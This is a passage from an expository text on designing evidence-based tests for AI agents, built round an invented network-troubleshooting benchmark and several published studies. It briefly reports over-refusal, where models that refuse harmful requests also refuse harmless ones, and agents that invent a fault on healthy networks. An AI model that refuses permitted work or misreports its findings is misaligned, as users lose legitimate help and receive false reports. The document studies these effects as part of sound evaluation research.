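### How finely to divide them

Shute and colleagues warn that a coarse competency model gives too little specific evidence, while a fine one adds complexity and takes more resources. The level of detail should depend on the decision the score will inform. A company choosing between two finished products may need only a score for overall troubleshooting skill, but a developer deciding whether to add a command reference needs a separate score for each of the two abilities.

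Dividing a competency more finely also leaves less evidence for each ability. If an agent finds half the faults in 30 networks, the standard error of its success rate is about 9 percentage points. If the designers split troubleshooting into six abilities and each network gave evidence about only one, each estimate would rest on five networks and have a standard error of about 22 points. The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark has 135 Kiswahili items for 63 combinations of nine language areas and seven school levels. Lelièvre and colleagues use this grid to cover the curriculum and make no claims about single areas or levels.

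### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The claims in the table are about capability, but a buyer may also want to know whether the agent tends to check a suspected cause before reporting it. An agent could find every fault when told to be careful and still guess in ordinary use. Capability can be tested in the best available set-up, but measuring a tendency requires running the agent under normal instructions and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

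More of a capability is normally better, while a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too cautious takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so only moderate caution leads to the best choice. Their model multiplies two curves of the kind used in item response theory:

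P(success) ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that works for the task, and a sets how sharply success falls outside it. If there is no upper limit, the second curve equals 1 and the formula becomes the usual one for a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from capabilities and tendencies together than from either alone.

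Human psychology supplies many candidate tendencies, but the same doubt applies about whether they carry over to AI. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) offer scoring guides and test items for 28 of them. They separate a need for power from valuing power because research on people does, and they say that nobody has yet shown that the distinction holds for artificial agents. They also had a language model judge which range of a tendency each item called for. Its judgment matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This check tested the items and did not measure any system's tendencies.

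Combining several tendencies into one score can hide important information. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single "safety" variable would combine a desirable tendency with its unwanted side effect.

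### When a new model arrives

Developers may replace the tested model within months. If the job stays the same, designers can keep the variables and the wording of the claims, but they need new evidence for the new model's values on those variables and should recheck the assumed relations among them. According to *BenchScope* (2026), the number of dimensions depends on both the benchmark and the population of models, so researchers should recalculate it as models change.

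Krakauer found signs of such a change on four benchmarks. The general factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to release models specialised in reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. For the network test, it would be sensible for the designers to drop the 80% assumption for each new generation until they have tested it. If every new agent reaches "high" on planning, they can add a value above it, perhaps for networks with two faults, and keep the existing claims unchanged so that old and new results stay comparable.

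### Building on an unfinished theory

Critics can object that all this lacks a foundation. A designer of fractions tests can draw on long research into how children learn fractions, but no comparable research exists for machines. *Position* (2025) calls for tests made specifically for AI. It argues that comparing people and models on a human test requires measurement invariance, meaning the items measure the same thing in both groups, and cites a personality test where this fails. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to models but describes the analogy with human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive. Mislevy's own later view that abilities are patterns people learn in a community makes the transfer to machines even harder.

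Designers can treat a competency model as a hypothesis and test it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six rival structures on data from more than 4,000 models. A structure with unrelated abilities, one per benchmark, fitted the pattern of scores worst. The most flexible structure fitted best but predicted held-out responses much less well than a simpler one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. All six left some links between items unexplained, so none is complete, but the comparison gave reasons to prefer some over others.

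In the invented test, designers can check more directly whether planning and knowledge of commands are distinct abilities by running every agent twice, with and without a command reference. If they are distinct, the reference should help agents that are high on planning and low on commands, and do little for agents with the opposite profile. If both groups improve equally, the designers should revise the competency model. This experiment is easier with machines than with people, because the tester can clear an agent's memory and have it attempt the same network again without remembering the fault.

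## Abilities as patterns learned in a community, and whether machines fit

*Sociocognitive Foundations of Educational Measurement* (Mislevy, 2018) describes people as acting by recognising and using patterns they have picked up from others. This differs from how a competency model can easily be read, as a description of something inside the examinee, with troubleshooting skill being a quantity a person has, like height.

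These patterns can be linguistic, such as grammar, or cultural, such as what it means to be sick or married. They can also be substantive, meaning they concern the content of a field, such as strategies for tracing faults in computer networks. Every meaningful action draws on all three kinds. A technician who hears "the internet is down" has to understand the sentence, know that office workers often say this when only their own computer has lost its connection, and know what to check next.

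People learn many patterns, including their first language, without being taught. They learn others by joining in with more experienced people, at first in minor roles. Mislevy calls what each person takes away from these experiences "resources". No two people have had the same experiences, so no two have the same resources, but people with similar experiences develop similar resources. The patterns exist only as regularities in what many people do. English varies between speakers and places, yet it is stable enough that people can still read a play Shakespeare wrote 400 years ago.

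### A construct as a tester's summary

Mislevy (2025), in *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment*, describes a construct as an outsider's summary of consistencies in someone's behaviour, made for some purpose, rather than a variable in their head. Two pupils may think about a problem in different ways, but a model with a single ability variable, θ, can represent the difference only as a higher or lower value of θ. The tester reasons as if each pupil had some amount of θ that caused their answers. That isn't literally true, so the tester has to show that it is a good enough approximation for these pupils and this decision. Constructs still aren't arbitrary, because they summarise real patterns in behaviour.

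Psychologists who think of abilities as traits expect scores to generalise "pretty far" beyond the test, while those who tie knowledge to social situations think "I wouldn't bet on it", according to *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003). For the trait view, the paper quotes the psychologist Charles Spearman, who held in 1927 that any test would measure general intelligence equally well if it correlated with it equally highly, however ridiculous the tasks looked. Only data can settle how far scores generalise in a particular case, but Mislevy's *Four Metaphors We Need to Understand Assessment* gives reasons for caution: some students can use algebra in algebra tests and nowhere else, and some candy sellers can use it in their trade but not in tests.

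### What a low mark means

Mislevy's thought experiment about the expert chemist still learning German and the German undergraduate, who both get a low mark on a chemistry test in German, shows why the tester needs to know something about the examinee. Suppose that half of all examinees are weak in chemistry and half are weak in German, and that the two weaknesses are unrelated. Examinees who are strong in both subjects get a low mark one time in ten, and everyone else gets one nine times in ten. With these invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

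| What the tester knows about the examinee | Probability of weak chemistry before the test | After a low mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 64% |
| Native speaker of German | 50% | 90% |
| Weak in German | 50% | 50% |

The low mark is strong evidence about the undergraduate's chemistry, but not about the chemistry of someone with weak German, who would probably have got a low mark anyway. If the tester knows an examinee is an expert chemist but doesn't know how good their German is, the same mark raises the probability of weak German from 50% to 90%.

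Mislevy therefore counts three kinds of data in any test: features of the performance, features of the task, and what the tester knows about the examinee in relation to the task. The statistical model usually leaves out this background knowledge, but the interpretation depends on it. Mislevy gives the example of using a formula to add the numbers from 1 to 100. A pupil who does this may just be repeating last week's lesson, but the young Carl Friedrich Gauss invented the formula on the spot, which was evidence of exceptional ability.

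Designers can also use tasks that require background knowledge if they restrict the test to people who have it. *An Introduction to Design Patterns in Language Assessment* (Wei, Mislevy and Kanal, 2008) describes the Occupational English Test, which Australia has used for health professionals who trained overseas. In one task, a physiotherapist has to explain the advantages and disadvantages of a wheelchair, a walking frame and a walking stick to an elderly patient recovering from a stroke. Someone without medical training might fail because they had nothing to say. The designers assume that every examinee has the basic medical knowledge, so they can treat a poor explanation mainly as evidence of weak English. Separate examinations test clinical knowledge later.

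### Extending the account to machines

Mislevy developed this account for human examinees. It can be extended into an argument about machines, which he did not make himself:

1. A tester who draws conclusions from a score relies on a background that the examinees share.
2. Human examinees roughly share such a background.
3. Language models acquired their patterns in a different way, from text and from rewards during training.
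4. A warrant that holds for people may therefore fail for models.

Law school admissions provide an example of such a warrant. The American admissions test that Mislevy discussed in 2003 included logic puzzles, such as working out which parakeets belong in which cage. Lawyers don't solve such puzzles at work. The test included them because students who could solve them tended to do better in law school. That correlation was found in people, so it gives no assurance that a language model that solves the puzzles will be good at legal reasoning.

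Assuming a shared background has misled testers before. Mislevy mentions testers who judged recent immigrants to the United States unintelligent because of low IQ scores, which unfamiliarity with the country could explain. But some claims depend much less on background. If a tester claims only that a pupil can solve 80% of two-digit subtraction problems, a random sample of such problems is enough to support the claim, whatever the pupil's history. Likewise, a claim that an agent finds 80% of the faults in a defined family of simulated networks doesn't require assuming that the agent resembles a technician. People make that assumption when they conclude from a networking exam that the agent can repair networks, or from the simulated networks that it can handle a real office network.

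People share a background only roughly, as the chemist and the candy sellers show, and sometimes an institution has to create a shared background. Before 2000, students at the Cisco Networking Academy had very unequal access to routers and switches. Mislevy describes how the academy developed a network simulator that gave all of them the same chance to practise. These differences among people make the contrast with machines less sharp, but human examinees still have much in common that no test designer would think to write down.

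Models did learn differently from people, but they have encountered many of the same patterns because their training text records many human practices, including grammar, legal argument and network repair. The greater difficulty for testers may be that they rarely know what a particular model's training data included. A model that solves a hard problem could have worked out the solution, like Gauss, or already been taught it, like the pupil who had the lesson last week. Fauss notes that training data contain virtually the whole internet, so some or all of a test may be in them.

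### Hard items, easy items and the structure of scores

If human warrants fail for models, one sign should be that models pass items people find hard and fail items people find easy. Fauss suggests, without giving measurements, that language models might be highly literate but lack some basic skills that tests for people assume. For example, a test of critical thinking may allow for differences in literacy, but it probably assumes that everyone can count and knows north from south.

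A tester can check for it with the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which items differ only in difficulty. Take a hard item of difficulty b₁ and an easy one of difficulty b₂, both estimated from human examinees. The model gives

P(hard right, easy wrong) / P(easy right, hard wrong) = e^(−(b₁ − b₂))

Ability cancels out of this ratio, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong examinees. If the difficulties differ by 4, it is about 1 to 55. Among 50 such pairs in which the examinee got exactly one item right, the tester should expect about one reversal. An agent with 15 reversals doesn't fit the human scale, so no single value of θ on that scale can describe it properly. The agent might lack a basic skill, or it might have seen the hard items in training. Mislevy recommends looking for such misfit, and for items that are unusually hard for one group compared with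 another of similar ability, because either can mean the usual interpretation of the scores is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the structure of human abilities doesn't carry over to models. Zan and colleagues found that summarisation benchmarks were scattered, and *Position* cites results from a personality test. But the scatter may partly reflect the choice of models and benchmarks, and a personality test is very different from a test of ability. These results justify checking each warrant before applying it to a model, but they don't show that warrants that hold for humans usually fail for models.

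### Two readings of a language model

Nobody in the works discussed here applies the sociocognitive account to language models, and it supports two opposite readings of them.

On one reading, the account fits language models better than it fits people. If abilities are patterns that exist across a community, a system trained on a vast record of that community's writing has learned from the right source. Examinees don't have to be alike inside, because Mislevy already allows that people with very different resources can get the same score. Testers who accept the account would also expect performance to depend on circumstances. For example, they would expect gaps like the large one Starace found between Claude Opus 4.7's scores with different scaffolds, which a trait psychologist would have to explain away.

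The opposite reading starts from how people acquire the patterns. In Mislevy's book, people learn them by taking part in activities with others in a physical and social world. Mislevy also cites simulations that aim to teach a profession's identity and values along with its skills. A language model has no body and no standing in a community, and it loses nothing when a repair goes wrong. It may have been trained on thousands of accounts of network failures, but it has never had a colleague waiting for the file server to come back. If people learn caution partly from such experiences, a model might have learned every command and still lack the caution that a technician with that knowledge usually has.

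Both readings could be right about different claims. Text may contain nearly all the patterns needed to name a fault from a written description. It may leave out something that people learn from consequences about when to stop and ask somebody, although developers could also train an agent in simulated networks where mistakes have consequences. The agent's lack of a body isn't enough to show that it will fail, but it is a reason to include tasks that would reveal a lack of practical experience.

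Even if the account is a poor description of how machines learn, its advice to testers still applies. Mislevy recommends spelling out the argument behind an established test whenever testers use it for a new purpose or the population taking it changes. Both conditions hold when testers give a human exam to a language model.

### Whether AI should take human tests

Fauss, a researcher at ETS, goes further and argues that neither benchmarks nor traditional tests are appropriate for evaluating modern language models. He considers two kinds of evidence that testing companies use to defend their exams. The first is that scores predict later performance. Scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate with later academic success, but a model can get an excellent score and will never enrol in college, so there is no later success to predict. The second is based on the test's content.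 A person who does well on an algebra test probably understands the laws of algebra, but researchers still don't know to what extent models learn general laws.

He also asks whether "critical thinking" is the same ability in people and in different kinds of AI, and whether each kind of intelligence will need its own test. Some future systems may learn by observing and interacting with their surroundings instead of mainly from text, so a test made for language models might not suit them either. *Position* likewise calls for tests made specifically for AI.

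One possible reply is that the lack of a later outcome is specific to college admissions. Models now do paid work, so an employer can check whether their exam scores predict how well they do it. In the invented network test, the company could give ten agents both a networking exam and the thirty simulated networks. If both tests rank the agents similarly, the exam may be a cheap substitute for the networks, at least for agents like these. Ten agents are too few for a precise answer, and the company would have to repeat the check for new kinds of model.

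Separate tests also make it hard for a company to compare an AI agent with a technician when deciding which should do its helpdesk work. Testing both on a sample of the actual work avoids much of this problem, because both can attempt it and the claim is about the work itself. Fauss sees early forms of such tests at companies that try out a new model before using it for customer service. These tests often start as collections of benchmarks and improve as the companies add problems that earlier models handled badly. However, they are often proprietary and limited in scope.

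A human exam can still be useful if designers identify the assumptions behind it and check them separately. Suppose a vendor reports that its helpdesk agent passed a networking exam written for trainees. The buyer could list what a pass normally implies about a trainee:

| What a pass suggests about a trainee | Why this is usually true of people | Invented check for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
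| Can repair a network as well as answer questions about one | The course included laboratory practice | Find faults in unfamiliar simulated networks |
| Can keep track of which ports are faulty | Nearly all adults can count and keep a list | Count the disabled ports in a long command output |
| Won't disconnect a working server to test a guess | Trainees have seen what happens to the people who depend on it | Diagnose a fault where the quickest test would cut off other users |

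If the agent passes the exam but fails to count the ports, the buyer has found a weakness that examiners would almost never need to test for in a trainee.

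## The task model: specifying families of tasks

The competency model defines the claim to be made from a score, and the task model specifies the family of tasks that could support that claim. Designers create a particular task from the task model by choosing the materials and setting the variables, as Gao, Chen and colleagues explain in *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026).

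An item is a single task, and a dataset is a collection of tasks, which a team can assemble without a rule for what belongs. In the invented network test, one simulated network with a mistyped address is an item, and a folder of thirty such networks is a dataset. The task model is the specification that all thirty follow. Designers can use it to tell whether a new network belongs in the test, and to replace all thirty networks while keeping the same claim.

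### Design patterns

Before writing a technical specification, designers can set out the argument for a family of tasks in a design pattern, the prose form that the BioKIDS team used. The form comes from Principled Assessment Designs for Inquiry (PADI), an American project on tests of scientific inquiry. Mislevy and Riconscente describe its fields, which designers of the invented network test might fill in like this:

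| Field | What it is for | Invented entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale | Gives the warrant | An agent that plans well picks checks that rule out many causes at once, so it can find faults in networks it has never seen. |
| Focal abilities | Name what the claim is about | Planning a diagnosis |
| Additional abilities | List what else a task may demand | Knowing device commands; reading English; remembering earlier results |
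| Potential work products | List what the examinee could produce | Final report; log of commands |
| Potential observations | List qualities to look for in that work | Whether the report names the right device; how many checks were redundant |
| Potential rubrics | Suggest ways of scoring | Compare the named device with the planted fault |
| Characteristic features | State what every task needs | An unfamiliar network with a fault that commands can reveal |
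| Variable features | State what designers may change | Network size; kind of fault; misleading symptoms; a command reference |

Work products and observations have separate fields because one piece of work can support different claims. An essay about a chemical process is evidence of writing ability if scorers look at how the paragraphs connect, and of chemistry knowledge if they look at whether it describes the process correctly.

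Patterns also help designers see what they give up by choosing one kind of task. Mislevy and Riconscente compare well-defined problems with ill-defined ones. A well-defined problem shows how a student carries out a procedure but not how the student would have framed the problem. An ill-defined problem shows the framing but gives little evidence about the procedure if the student can't get started. The same tradeoff would apply to choosing between a specific complaint, such as "computer 3 can't reach the file server," and a vague one, such as "everything is slow."

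### What the variables do

*On the roles of task model variables in assessment design* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 1999) describes several roles that task model variables can have. A single variable often has more than one role.

The most familiar job is setting difficulty. A task tells testers most when its difficulty lies near the border between the levels they want to separate. Almond, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *How Task Features Impact Evidence From Assessments Embedded in Simulations and Games*, measure this with the weight of evidence that an observation E gives for a claim H:

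W = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose agents that plan well find the fault in a network 80% of the time and other agents find it 40% of the time. Finding the fault then doubles the odds that an agent plans well. If the fault is so easy to find that the rates are 98% and 95%, finding it barely changes the odds.

Making a task harder doesn't always make it more informative. Almond and colleagues point out that translating a mathematics problem into Sanskrit would reduce the number of correct answers without requiring more mathematics. Designers of the network test could make the same mistake by adding devices until the command outputs no longer fit in the agent's memory.

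Designers can also use variables to focus a task on one ability. Supplying the command reference makes the task a test of planning, while withholding the reference and using an unusual brand of switch makes it a test of command knowledge.

Test designers can also use task model variables to control coverage, by setting a quota for each value of a variable. In an example from Almond and colleagues, quotas keep a test of graphs and tables from using only graphs.

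Finally, variables help designers describe results, because a claim can refer to them. A buyer learns more from "finds 80% of faults in networks of up to 20 devices" than from "scores 80%".

### Generating tasks automatically

Once the variables are explicit, a computer can fill in their values. Almond and colleagues illustrate automatic item generation with a template for word problems about journeys. The template has blanks for the traveller, the means of transport, the distances, the speeds and the units, plus rules for which values can go together. In one resulting problem, Aaron walks x miles at 2 miles per hour and then cycles 9 miles at 3 miles per hour. The journey takes 5 hours, so x is 4.

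Test designers call a task feature a radical if changing it alters the evidence the task provides, for instance by making the task harder. An incidental, such as Aaron's name, is a feature they can change without affecting the evidence. The way a distance is expressed is a radical, because replacing a known distance with an algebraic expression can turn an arithmetic problem into an algebra problem.

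Numbers can be radicals or incidentals. If Aaron cycles 10 miles instead of 9, x becomes 3⅓, and Almond and colleagues note that students find such problems much harder because they expect a whole number. Larger numbers and fractions also add difficulty. Even decoration can matter. In their physics game, a spider's web that the designers drew as scenery gave players somewhere to hang a pendulum. Almond and colleagues therefore treat a designer's list of radicals and incidentals as a theory to check with the people who will take the test.

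One way to test it is to predict difficulty from the features. The linear logistic test model, which Fischer introduced in 1973, replaces the separate difficulty b of each item in a Rasch model with a sum:

b = c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the value of a feature, each weight w is the difficulty that the feature adds, and c is a constant. An incidental feature should have a weight near zero. Susan Embretson and Richard Luecht have built broader design methods around such predictions.

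### Twenty-four kinds of network

Designers of the invented test might choose three variables: the number of devices in the network (6, 20 or 60), the fault (a mistyped address, a disabled port, a missing route or a stopped service), and whether the complaint describes the problem accurately or adds a misleading symptom that points to a healthy device. These choices give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. With 10 networks per combination, differing only in incidental details such as device names and addresses, the designers have 240 tasks from which to draw the thirty for an ordinary test.

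Suppose they run two agents on all 240, and each finds 144 faults, or 60%. The table adds up the four kinds of fault, so each entry is out of 40:

| Devices | Agent A, accurate complaint | Agent A, misleading symptom | Agent B, accurate complaint | Agent B, misleading symptom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 37 | 13 | 37 | 35 |
| 20 | 36 | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| 60 | 35 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Agents A and B both find 60% of faults on average, so a company couldn't choose between them on that figure alone. Agent A finds 90% of faults when the complaint is accurate and 30% when it isn't, whatever the size of the network. Inaccurate complaints hardly affect agent B, but its success rate falls from 90% in the smallest networks to 29% in the largest. A company with many small offices should buy B, and one with large offices and reliable complaints should buy A.

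The designers can also use the results to test their theory of difficulty. If they had predicted that a misleading symptom adds 1.5 to b, they would expect an agent that succeeds 90% of the time without one to succeed about 67% of the time with one. Agent A does far worse, and B is almost unaffected. No single weight describes both agents, so the designers should report the two conditions separately.

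Each cell has too few tasks to interpret alone. With 10 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Pooling all 120 tasks with a misleading symptom reduces it to about 5 points, though the true uncertainty is larger if the model tends to succeed or fail on tasks from the same template together.

The designers can check the incidental features by running an agent on each network several times. If the agent always solves six of the ten networks in a cell and never solves the other four, something the designers thought harmless is affecting the result.

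### GSM-Symbolic and its numbers

Several AI benchmarks use templates in much the same way, although their makers don't present them as applications of ECD. The best known is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems, into templates whose names and numbers can vary. They then generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 parallel tests of 100 questions, and evaluated 25 models on them.

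Names and numbers were meant to be incidentals, and Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K so that the arithmetic would not get harder. Changing names affected scores less than changing numbers. The best and worst of the 50 tests differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range, often more than one standard deviation above the average. One possible reason is that the original questions had leaked into the training data.

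Chance alone can produce a wide range of scores between tests. A model that gets 80% of questions right has a standard error of 4 points on a test of 100 questions. If each answer were an independent draw, the best and worst of 50 tests would typically differ by about 18 points. The observed spread shows that models solved some versions of a problem and failed others, but not that some tests were harder overall.

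Mirzadeh and colleagues also deliberately varied the difficulty. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs less per minute after the first 10 minutes. A harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on bills above $10. Average accuracy fell with each added clause, as the researchers had expected.

In another variant, they added an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Such details reduced scores by up to 65%, and even stronger models such as o1-preview did considerably worse with them than without. Mirzadeh and colleagues took their results as a sign that language models match patterns rather than reason logically. But their conclusion rests on the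 models of 2024, and language models have since become far better at mathematics.

Later work also weakened the evidence for it. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez retested 20 open models, using a statistical model that allows for differences between questions. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change in performance with the original prompt format. The generated questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' intention, so some of the lower scores could come from harder arithmetic. The models whose performance changed had different weaknesses, such as losing track of which quantity a number referred to, so a single explanation for all of them is unlikely.

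Randomly sampling versions of a template can also miss the hardest ones. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the versions that a given model finds most difficult. They measured how much the model's working differed from its working on versions it had solved, and changed one blank at a time to increase that difference. Across 300 templates in mathematics, finance and engineering, the search lowered performance by up to five times as much as random sampling did. The seven models were older open ones, and a search for the worst cases can't show how often ordinary users would meet them. But the results show that changes which preserve a problem's logic can differ greatly in their effect on performance.

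### Newer generated benchmarks

*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that models that write out long reasoning before they answer did much better than earlier language models across variations of this kind in short logic puzzles. But for models that had learned their reasoning from other models' outputs, scores still fluctuated strongly between variations.

*A2RBench* (2026) has 1,054 abstract reasoning tasks, some original and the rest generated variants. Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8% on the originals and 41.0% on the variants, and GPT-5 scored 38.9% and 39.0%, so the variants were about as hard as the originals on average. But swapping familiar symbols for others lowered GPT-5's score by 17.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 4.6. Like the two invented agents, these models have similar overall scores but different weaknesses.

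*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses generated tasks that are easy but tedious for people, with parameters that control how large or complex they are. As the designers predicted, raising the parameters made the tasks harder, and the leading models of the time, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when the parameters were large enough. It is less clear which ability the harder tasks tested. Almond and colleagues warn that six-digit numbers cause careless errors in students who understand the mathematics, and a very long task could cause similar errors in a model.

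### Real tests of network troubleshooting

Two recent benchmarks closely resemble the invented example. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates network problems from a description of the network's possible states and the actions that change them. For a troubleshooting task, the generator adds hidden faults to a healthy network, and the agent must restore it. Each task has a difficulty level from 1 to 3.

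Zhou and colleagues tested five agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which are now old models. In a related task, planning the capacity of a data centre, correctness fell sharply at higher levels, as intended. But every agent found it hard to add a device, so the kind of action mattered as well as the level. Generating more tasks also made the agents easier to compare. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 1.4 with 5,000. One agent that was hard to tell apart from two others on 100 planning tasks was clearly the best on 5,000.

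In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) varied the complaint as well as the network. Their 200 scenarios use eight emulated networks, which run real networking software on virtual devices. In 80 scenarios, the complaint describes a real fault accurately. In 24 it blames a healthy device, and in another 24 it gives the wrong cause. In the remaining 72, the network is healthy and the complaint is mistaken. They ran each of three agents three times on every scenario. Two of the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one used GPT-5.

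When a network had a real fault, inaccurate complaints had little effect on the agents' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.932 with accurate complaints, 0.957 when the complaint blamed the wrong device and 0.911 when it gave the wrong cause. The agents could observe the real fault, so they stopped pursuing the false explanation. On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.820. The agents often disproved the reported problem but kept looking until they found some harmless condition to blame.

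Tseng and colleagues then rewrote each of the 72 mistaken complaints in five ways and left the network unchanged. An identifier is a checkable detail, such as an address or a device name.

| Complaint about a healthy network | Identifiers per complaint | Average score | Answers that reported a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 3.2 | 0.820 | 17% |
| Non-technical, sure of a cause | 2.1 | 0.820 | 16% |
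| The same, but unsure | 2.1 | 0.638 | 35% |
| The same, unsure and without identifiers | 0 | 0.497 | 47% |
| Hesitant novice, no cause | 1.9 | 0.675 | 31% |
| The same novice, confident tone | 1.9 | 0.714 | 28% |

A confident tone in the novice's complaint changed scores little, while removing identifiers lowered them by 14 points. Tseng and colleagues conclude that checkable detail matters more than confidence. However, making the non-technical complaint sound unsure lowered scores by 18 points, with the same number of identifiers. A definite accusation may help because the agent can test and reject it. Most of the 18-point drop came from one agent, Claude Code, whose score fell from 0.911 to 0.486. The averages also exclude runs in which an agent used up its 20 turns without answering.

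These results suggest a change to the invented task model, which puts one fault in every network. An agent that always reports a fault could do well on all 240 tasks and then send technicians to repair healthy equipment. The designers should add networks with no fault and extend the claim to cover recognising them.

### Flawed templates, training and missing tasks

A mistake in a template spreads to every task made from it. Suppose the script that disables a port in the invented test doesn't account for a second cable. The computer can still reach the server, and all 60 disabled-port tasks are wrong. Tseng and colleagues guard against this by running a check after planting each fault. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random versions of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Once the mistake is found, correcting one script repairs all 60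 tasks. But generating thousands more tasks doesn't correct a bad assumption in the template, and the smaller margin of error can make the results seem more reliable than they are.

Developers can also train a model on a generator's output. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on the capacity-planning tasks. After training on level 2 alone, it solved every level 2 task and failed at level 3. After training on all three levels, it scored above 0.96 at each. Testing it on fresh tasks from the same generator would not have revealed that it had been trained on that family.

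Fresh tasks protect against memorised answers, because a model that has memorised the location of a fault gains nothing if the next network has its fault elsewhere. Whether practice on the family is a problem depends on the claim. A company that only needs an agent to find these four faults in networks of these sizes has no reason to object to such practice. If the claim covers unfamiliar faults, the designers should keep at least one kind of fault out of the public generator and compare scores on it with scores on the other kinds.

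A generator produces only what its designers can describe with variables, and this limit is the hardest to overcome. Real offices have loose cables that fail when someone moves a desk, and settings that a former employee changed without telling anyone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have missing measurements and hidden dependencies that an emulator can't fully reproduce. *Towards a Playground to Democratize Experimentation and Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2025) proposes, as future work, using templates to create some faults and language models to invent others from a network's configuration files.

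Designers can also combine generated and handmade material. Tseng and colleagues wrote all their complaints by hand and used software to build the networks. In the invented test, the designers could recreate twenty faults from the company's helpdesk records. If an agent does well on the 240 generated networks but badly on those twenty faults, the task model is probably missing a feature that matters in the company's offices.

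## Evidence rules: turning a piece of work into scorable facts

A task model specifies what an agent will face and what it must submit. Designers then write evidence rules, which set out what facts to record about each work product and turn them into observable variables. Mislevy and Riconscente distinguish work products from observables by grammar. Work products are nouns, such as an essay or a log, while observables describe qualities, such as how accurate the essay is. A rule may be an answer key, a rubric or a computer program.

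An evidence rule describes one performance, while the measurement model estimates ability. In the tennis example of Shute and colleagues, a scorer gives a forehand 0, 1 or 2 for each of form, control and power. For control, a 2 means the ball landed inside the line where the opponent could hardly reach it. A player called Li gets 1 for each, and these three scores are the observables. A second step then adds them up to 3 out of 6, which counts as a "medium" forehand. A coach who thinks power matters less can change the second step without watching the stroke again.

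Choosing the observables can be harder than scoring them. Mislevy and Gitomer (1995), in *The Role of Probability-Based Inference in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, call this one of their toughest challenges in building HYDRIVE, the trainer for aircraft mechanics. A mechanic's actions don't come divided into defined variables, as the examples in statistics textbooks do. Comparing experts with novices helped with the choice. Novices often tested neighbouring parts one after another, while experts looked for tests that would rule out large sections of the system at once.

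### Rules for the network test

In the invented network test, the agent leaves two work products: its report and a log of every command with its output. Suppose the three computers connect to the switch, the switch to the router, and the router to the file server. The complaint is that computer 3 can't open files on the server. Before writing rules, the designers list nine possibilities:

- Computer 3 has a mistyped address or a missing route.
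- The switch port to computer 3 or the one to the router is disabled.
- The router's port to the server is disabled.
- The server has a mistyped address, a missing route or a stopped file service.
- Nothing is wrong.

They can then write four rules, each with a reason that links it to an ability in the competency model:

| Question | Evidence rule | Reason | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent find the fault? | Compare the device and cause in the report with the planted fault. | An agent needs both abilities to reach the right answer regularly. | Both |
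| Did each test narrow the possibilities? | Count the accepted commands whose output ruled out at least one remaining possibility. | An agent that plans well chooses tests whose results it can use. | Planning a diagnosis |
| Were the commands valid? | Count the commands that the device accepted. | An agent that knows a device's commands rarely gets an error. | Knowing device commands |
| Did the agent stop once it had enough evidence? | Count the possibilities left at the report, and any commands after only one was left. | An agent that keeps track of its evidence can tell when it has an answer. | Planning a diagnosis |

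The second rule skips rejected commands, so that a spelling mistake counts against command knowledge but not planning. The observables still overlap, and the measurement model has to account for that. The fourth rule should allow one or two more commands after only one possibility is left, because careful technicians often repeat a decisive test.

Writing down the reason for each rule exposes weak ones. For example, an agent can collect the settings of all six devices in a second with one script, so the time a technician spends on each test is a weak reason to reward agents for using few commands. That rule makes sense only if the claim covers networks where such a script would return too much to read, or where extra commands would disturb users.

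### Two logs that end in the same answer

Suppose the planted fault is the disabled switch port to computer 3, and two invented agents both report it correctly. "Left" is the number of possibilities that remain after each step.

| Step | Systematic agent | Left | Lucky agent | Left |
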